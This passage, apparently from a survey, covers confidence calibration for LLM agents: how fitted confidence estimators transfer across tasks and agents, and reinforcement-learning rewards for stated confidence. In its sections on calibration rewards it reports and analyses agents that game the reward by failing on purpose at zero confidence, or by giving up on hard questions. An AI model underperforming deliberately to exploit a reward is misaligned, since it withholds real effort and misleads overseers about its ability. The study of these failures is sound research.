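### Does a fitted estimator work on new tasks?

A new task may have no labelled runs, so it would help if an estimator fitted on other tasks still worked. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* tested this by fitting its estimator on each of the eight benchmarks and applying it unchanged to the other seven, using the same GPT-4.1-based agent throughout.

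| Fitted on → applied to | ECE, transferred | ECE, fitted directly | AUROC, transferred | AUROC, fitted directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA → HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| SimpleQA → GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| HotpotQA → MATH-500 | 0.278 | 0.048 | 0.802 | 0.816 |
| MMLU-Pro → Humanity's Last Exam | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |
| Humanity's Last Exam → SimpleQA | 0.648 | 0.068 | 0.696 | 0.752 |

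The paper emphasises pairs like the first one, where the transferred model did as well as one fitted directly. Over all 56 pairs, transferred models do worse on average. Their average ECE is 0.24, compared with 0.07 for models fitted directly. The difference in average AUROC is smaller, at 0.66 compared with 0.72.

A change in the success rate explains much of this pattern. The agent succeeded in about 10% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam and about 75% on SimpleQA. A model that kept forecasting 10% on SimpleQA would have an ECE of about 0.65, and the measured value is 0.648. In the MMLU-Pro example, the transferred model ranks runs on Humanity's Last Exam as well as the direct model does, but its forecasts are about 50 percentage points too high.

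Fitting one model to seven benchmarks helps somewhat. On GAIA, which was not used to fit it, this general model had an ECE of 0.118, lower than the 0.142 of a model fitted on GAIA itself. But its Brier score was worse (0.245 compared with 0.233), and so was its AUROC. That Brier score is only slightly better than the 0.25 that results from forecasting 50% for every task, whatever the success rate.

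### Does it work on new agents?

The result is different when the tasks stay the same but the agent changes. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, September 2026) examined a predictor that reads the text of a run in progress, without using token probabilities, and stops the run once success or failure seems at least 95% certain. Cao trained the predictor on nine agents' attempts at the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and applied it to a tenth, repeating this until each of the ten agents had been the one left out of training. This covered 4,989 runs.

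The predictor made 2,465 early forecasts of success with a mean confidence of 96.6%, and 94.6% of those runs succeeded, so calibration carried over well on average. But for one agent, GPT-5 mini, only 78% of the 235 runs that the predictor stopped as successes had succeeded, 19 points below the predictor's confidence. A user who stopped that agent's runs based on these forecasts would expect one in thirty accepted repairs to have failed, when about one in five would have.

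Cao also checked whether differences in success rates caused such gaps, by shifting the odds of every forecast to match the new agent's true success rate. The gap for GPT-5 mini shrank only to 14 points. For forecasts of failure, the correction reduced the overall gap from 0.106 to 0.042, but nearly all of that reduction comes from Gemini 3 Pro, whose recorded success rate is 100%, probably because of a labelling fault. All 25 forecasts of failure for this agent therefore counted as wrong. Without them, the gap was about 0.04 before any correction. Differences in success rates therefore explain little of the gaps here, although they explain much when the tasks change.

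To find out whether such errors are widespread, Cao held out each of the 45 possible pairs of agents in turn, trained the predictor on the other eight, and compared its corrected gaps for the pair. The median difference was 1.8 percentage points for forecasts of success and 3.9 for forecasts of failure, below the 5-point threshold set in advance for a general problem. Two errors persisted whichever other agent was left out: overconfidence about GPT-5 mini's successes (a median of 14 points) and about Claude Opus 4.6's failures (11 points). These repetitions reuse the same runs by the two agents, so they provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent tests would, but the gaps also persisted when Cao resampled the tasks.

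The conditions favoured the predictor. All ten agents attempted the same 500 tasks, and the predictor's input includes the task description, so it may partly have learned which tasks are easy. The audit also covers only forecasts of at least 95%, and in 2,167 runs the forecast never reached that level. On the command-line tasks of TerminalBench, Cao could not confirm either error. The predictor's confidence was never high enough to forecast a success for GPT-5 mini, and the error for Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet the criterion for persistence.

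Both kinds of transfer therefore require some labelled runs from the new setting. If the model still ranks runs well and only the level of its estimates is wrong, a small number may be enough to refit the constant $b$. With 50 labelled runs, the standard error of the success rate is at most 7 percentage points, far less than the 50-point error in the MMLU-Pro example. Refitting $b$ cannot help a model that no longer ranks runs, such as the one fitted on GPQA, which had an AUROC of 0.505 on StrategyQA. The problem with GPT-5 mini showed up only in the outcomes of its own runs, so an average over many agents would not have exposed it.

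## Can agents be trained to report better-calibrated confidence?

Training can make an agent's stated confidence much less inflated, at least in small models, whereas an estimator fitted outside the agent doesn't change what the agent states. But some of the rewards used in this training also make the agent worse at its task. On long tasks, much of the improvement comes from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds.

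The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces an output, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Reasoning models are usually scored 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence they state, so guessing never scores worse than saying "I don't know". Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics this way in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. Its average confidence rose from about 88% to over 98%, and it became more overconfident even though its accuracy improved.

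### One reward for the answer and the confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error of the stated confidence $c$ from the usual point for a right answer:

$$R=Y-(c-Y)^2$$

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | −1 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

The lowest reward for a correct answer is zero, which is also the highest reward for a wrong one. Both occur when the agent reports 0% confidence. For the correct answer, the squared error of 1 cancels the point it earns.

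This might seem to invite deliberate failure, since a wrong answer at 0% is always safe. But if an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is

$$p\,[1-(1-c)^2]-(1-p)\,c^2=p^2-(c-p)^2$$

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $c$ equals $p$, the probability that the answer is correct. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so an agent that reports its confidence accurately gains by giving an answer that is more likely to be correct. Damani and colleagues prove that other proper scoring rules also work if their penalties are bounded. The logarithmic score fails because its penalty is unbounded and can outweigh any fixed reward for a correct answer.

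The weight on the squared error matters too. If it is 2 instead of 1, an accurately reported answer earns $2p^2-p$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. On hard questions, an agent then earns more by failing on purpose and reporting zero confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found this behaviour in a 3-billion-parameter model. On a version of HotpotQA with some evidence removed, doubling the weight cut accuracy from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 20% to 10% on hard ones. On difficult mathematics, accuracy fell to almost zero. With a weight of 1, accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of that achieved by training on correctness alone.

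Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, with the source paragraphs in the prompt and no tools. The resulting model had an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 after training on correctness alone, and almost the same accuracy (62.1% and 63.0%). Its Brier score was 0.21, better than the 0.235 it would have scored by giving every answer 62.1% confidence, so its confidence carried some information about individual answers. On six other sets of questions, its ECE was 0.21, which is still high but less than half the 0.46 after training on correctness alone.

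A second 7-billion-parameter model, trained only to rate the first one's answers, did nearly as well on HotpotQA. It ranked answers better in mathematics (an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67) but worse on the six other sets (0.58 compared with 0.68).

### Why search agents gave up

After their pilot study of tools, Xuan and colleagues applied the same reward to agents that search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. On Natural Questions, Qwen2.5-3B had an accuracy of 22.3%, compared with 43.1% after training on correctness alone. Qwen3-4B reached 28.5% instead of 45.7%. Qwen2.5-7B improved on Natural Questions but fell from 40.7% to 24.4% on SimpleQA. They attribute these losses to the fact that right and wrong answers can both receive a reward of zero.

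The proof that better answers receive a higher reward doesn't rule this out, because it assumes accurate confidence, and training starts with an overconfident agent. If an agent has a 30% chance of being right but states 90%, its expected reward is 0.09 − 0.36 = −0.27. Until it learns to lower its confidence, it gets a higher reward by giving up and stating 0%. Even an agent with accurate confidence gains little from effort on hard questions. Raising its chance of success from 5% to 15% adds 0.02 to its expected reward, compared with 0.10 when only correctness is rewarded.

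To separate the two ranges of rewards, Xuan and colleagues designed the **margin-separated calibration reward**:

$$R=\begin{cases}1+\beta_1\,[1-(1-c)^2] & \text{if the answer is right}\\[2pt] -\beta_2\,c^2 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

The positive weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how much confidence matters in each case. A right answer now earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. To find the confidence that earns the most, take the expected reward

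$$p+\beta_1p\,(2c-c^2)-\beta_2(1-p)\,c^2$$

and set its derivative with respect to $c$ to zero:

$$2\beta_1p\,(1-c)-2\beta_2(1-p)\,c=0$$

$$c^*=\frac{\beta_1p}{\beta_1p+\beta_2(1-p)}$$

For any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, this equals $p$ only if $\beta_1=\beta_2$. An agent with a 60% chance of being right earns the most reward by stating 43% if $\beta_1=1$ and $\beta_2=2$, or 75% if the weights are swapped. In general, the stated odds that earn the most reward are the true odds multiplied by $\beta_1/\beta_2$. Unequal weights therefore keep answers in the right order but make all the probabilities too high or all of them too low.

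Tan and colleagues derive a general condition that gives the same result. If the reward at stated confidence $c$ is $f(c)$ for a right answer and $g(c)$ for a wrong one, stating the true probability is optimal only if $f'(c)/(c-1)=g'(c)/c$. Here the left side is $-2\beta_1$ and the right side is $-2\beta_2$, so the condition requires $\beta_1=\beta_2$.

With equal weights $\beta$, the margin-separated reward is also less new than it looks. It can be rewritten as

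$$R=(1+\beta)\Bigl[Y-\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}(c-Y)^2\Bigr]$$

which is the reward of Damani and colleagues with a smaller weight on the squared error, multiplied by a constant. For $\beta=1/2$, that weight is 1/3, a version that Xuan and colleagues tested separately. Any weight below 1 creates a margin between right and wrong answers, so the two designs differ in substance only if $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ differ, and then the reward no longer favours the true probability.

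### Results for search and mathematics

The next table compares agents trained on correctness alone with agents trained on the margin-separated reward. All were trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, so SimpleQA tests them on unfamiliar questions. The last column gives the Brier score of a forecaster that always states the trained agent's success rate as its confidence.

| Model and questions | ECE | AUROC | Brier score after training | Brier score, constant forecast |
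|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Natural Questions | 0.528 → 0.303 | 0.600 → 0.699 | 0.303 | 0.248 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 0.363 → 0.238 | 0.563 → 0.637 | 0.255 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3-4B, Natural Questions | 0.452 → 0.272 | 0.634 → 0.724 | 0.272 | 0.248 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SimpleQA | 0.610 → 0.192 | 0.702 → 0.763 | 0.191 | 0.232 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SimpleQA | 0.441 → 0.150 | 0.776 → 0.837 | 0.156 | 0.242 |
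| Qwen3-4B, SimpleQA | 0.287 → 0.106 | 0.874 → 0.929 | 0.106 | 0.243 |

The largest fall in ECE was from 0.610 to 0.192, or 68%. The largest relative gain in AUROC was 17%, or about ten points, for Qwen2.5-3B on Natural Questions. Accuracy was at most 0.7 points lower than after training on correctness alone, and was often slightly higher. But the trained agents beat the constant forecast only on SimpleQA. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, all three still had worse Brier scores than the constant forecast.

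The ECE and the Brier score are almost identical in most rows. That would happen if the agents stated close to 0% or 100% nearly every time, because the squared error then nearly equals the absolute error. Ma, Wen and colleagues saw confidence collapse to such extremes in mathematics when using the reward of Damani and colleagues. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that in this kind of training, a model learns only from the confidence values it happens to produce. This probably contributes to the collapse, because a model that never says 40% can't learn that 40% would have earned a higher reward.

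Xuan and colleagues then gave the agents a live web search service without retraining them. Their accuracy stayed within a point of that of the agents trained on correctness alone, and their calibration was better overall. Confidence became better at separating correct from incorrect answers for Qwen2.5-3B, with AUROC rising from 0.659 to 0.823, but worse for Qwen3-4B, with AUROC falling from 0.825 to 0.765.

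They also trained Qwen2.5-3B with a code interpreter on mathematics. ECE fell from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500, but only from 0.692 to 0.573 on AIME 2024 and from 0.687 to 0.519 on AIME 2025. The agent remained extremely overconfident on both AIME sets, and its AUROC on AIME 2024 was only 0.548.

### Separate training signals

When a single reward covers the whole output, training that discourages a badly chosen confidence figure also discourages the solution before it, even if the solution is sound. To avoid this, Ma, Wen and colleagues reward the reasoning only for correctness and the confidence figure only for calibration. On five mathematics tests, Qwen3-8B trained this way averaged 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 under the combined reward of Damani and colleagues.

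In *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) use a similar separation for two search agents that work in sequence. The first answers part of a question and passes its answer and confidence to the second, which completes the task. A program computes each agent's confidence from the model's internal scores for two tokens that stand for high and low confidence, instead of having the agent write a number. This lets training adjust the confidence directly towards the outcome.

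With Qwen3-8B, the pair answered 59.0% of questions correctly, compared with 47.5% for a pair trained without confidence. Replacing the first agent's confidence with random numbers reduced accuracy to 49.3%, so the second agent was using that confidence. The final confidence had a Brier score of 0.195, compared with 0.302 when the agents wrote their confidence as text instead.

The same agents also worked in longer chains without further training. On questions that needed three steps, their Brier score was 0.190, better than the 0.235 of a constant forecast. On questions that needed four, it was 0.174, slightly worse than the constant forecast's 0.161. The AUROC was still 0.76, so the confidence still ranked answers well even though its level had become less accurate.

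### Training on the outcome of the whole run

All these rewards judge confidence in an answer the agent has just given. Hathidara instead trains an agent to forecast, at every step, whether the whole run will succeed. If $c_t$ is the confidence at step $t$ and $Y$ the outcome of the run, the main part of the reward for that step is

$$1-(c_t-Y)^2$$

The labels come from a group of runs on the same task, which this form of reinforcement learning already requires. Suppose the repair agent tries to fix the leap-year bug six times and succeeds twice. Training compares every forecast in the two successful runs with 1 and every forecast in the other four with 0. If the agent can't tell good attempts from bad ones and all the runs are equally long, its best forecast is one third at every step.

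Hathidara first trained Qwen2.5-7B offline, on recorded runs from ALFWorld, TextWorld (text adventure games) and WebShop. Each game had only one recorded run, so there were no multiple attempts at the same game to compare. The table shows how well different signals ranked steps from successful runs above steps from failed ones.

| AUROC | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, untrained | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
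| Stated confidence, trained | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Token uncertainty, untrained | 0.741 | 0.667 | 0.806 |
| Step number and output length only | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| Trained confidence, adjusted for step number and length | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |

Stated confidence improved from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85, and the 10% of steps with the highest confidence belonged to successful runs about 4.3 times as often as the average step. But step number and output length alone did better in ALFWorld and TextWorld, and the untrained model's token uncertainty also did better in ALFWorld. The adjusted figures still show that the trained agent had learned something beyond its position in the run. The WebShop results are based on only about 20 steps from successful runs.

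In the online experiments, the agent learned from its own live runs in ALFWorld. Each of 120 rounds had six attempts at each of four tasks, for 2,880 runs in all. Four versions of the reward reduced the ECE over all steps from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while the success rate stayed at about 20%.

Hathidara acknowledges that much of this improvement comes from the agent learning its base rate of success. Mean confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%, which is much closer to the share of the untrained agent's steps that belonged to successful runs (5.7%). A constant forecast of 5.7% would have a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored 0.044 to 0.054.

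Part of the remaining error probably comes from the reward. To keep forecasts away from 0% and 100%, two of the four versions add a bonus of $0.1\times4c(1-c)$, where $c$ is the stated confidence. The bonus is largest at 50%. When it is combined with the plain squared-error term, an agent with success probability $p$ maximizes its expected reward by stating $(p+0.2)/1.4$ instead of $p$, so an agent that is certain to fail does best by stating about 14%. These two versions ended with an ECE of about 0.115, compared with about 0.054 for the two that used a different bonus.

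Ranking improved less than calibration. Over the first three steps, the AUROC rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790, compared with 0.708 for an agent trained only to follow the required format. The gain came from recognising hard tasks sooner. Even at the first step, before the simulator had responded, the AUROC rose from 0.56 to at least 0.64.

The agent did not get better at telling which attempts at the same task would succeed. Hathidara had chosen this in advance as the main test, and none of the four versions passed it. In TextWorld, early forecasts seemed to improve on this test, but the agent trained only on format reached a similar AUROC (0.517 compared with 0.506).

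### Acting only when confidence is high

In **selective execution**, an agent goes ahead only when its confidence is high enough, and otherwise stops or hands the task over. The quality of this method depends on how often the agent goes ahead and how often it succeeds when it does. If the user fixes how often the agent goes ahead, for example by accepting the most confident 10% of cases, its confidence scores only need to rank the cases correctly. A rule such as "continue above 80%" also requires the scores to be calibrated.

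In the first three steps of ALFWorld runs, about 20% of steps belonged to runs that later succeeded. Among the 10% of these steps with the highest confidence, the share was 49% before training and 56% to 66% afterwards. Training did not make early confidence more useful for choosing which tasks to attempt. If the agent had attempted only the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence, it would have succeeded on 36% of them before training and 35% to 36% after. Hathidara calculated these figures from completed runs, so no agent stopped or handed over a task.

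On shorter tasks, the method works well. When Fan, Gao and colleagues kept only the 20% of answers with the highest confidence, accuracy was 86% to 97%, depending on the task, compared with 59% to 79% for all answers. Using confidence to choose which answers to recheck helped much less. A second search for the least confident 20% raised overall accuracy by 0.74 percentage points, while rechecking a random 20% lowered it by 0.17.

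### Larger models and harder tasks

The models in these experiments have 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The only 14-billion-parameter model was Hathidara's larger ALFWorld agent, whose AUROC rose by 0.032 (95% interval −0.016 to 0.073). None of these papers trains a frontier model, and the public release reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed contain no calibration results, so neither source shows whether such training would help frontier models. Larger models might benefit more, because they encode more information about their own limits, or less, because some are already better calibrated.

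Computing time is a greater obstacle for long tasks. Hathidara's experiments took about 200 hours of computing on single high-end processors, even though runs had at most 30 short steps and a simulator supplied every outcome label. A software repair can take 70 tool calls and a long test run, and a group of six attempts multiplies that computing time. An agent that books real flights can't make six attempts at the same booking. If a judge model supplies the labels and tends to accept confident work, training would reward the agent for sounding confident.

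The tasks also have to be of suitable difficulty. In live WebShop training, the agent succeeded in about 1% of held-out runs, too few to show whether its forecasts had improved.

Finally, the right forecast changes as the agent learns. In TextWorld, the success rate rose from 15% to 26% during training, so a forecast that was accurate at the start would have been 11 points too low by the end. Damani and colleagues suggest that constantly having to adapt may make the learned confidence more robust. Fan, Gao and colleagues finish training the first agent before the second begins, which avoids part of the problem because the quality of the reports the second learns from stays stable.

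Neither approach helps if conditions change after training. For example, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on SimpleQA more than doubled when it moved from the old copy of Wikipedia to live web search. To stay calibrated after such a change, the agent would have to detect from the search results that its evidence had improved.
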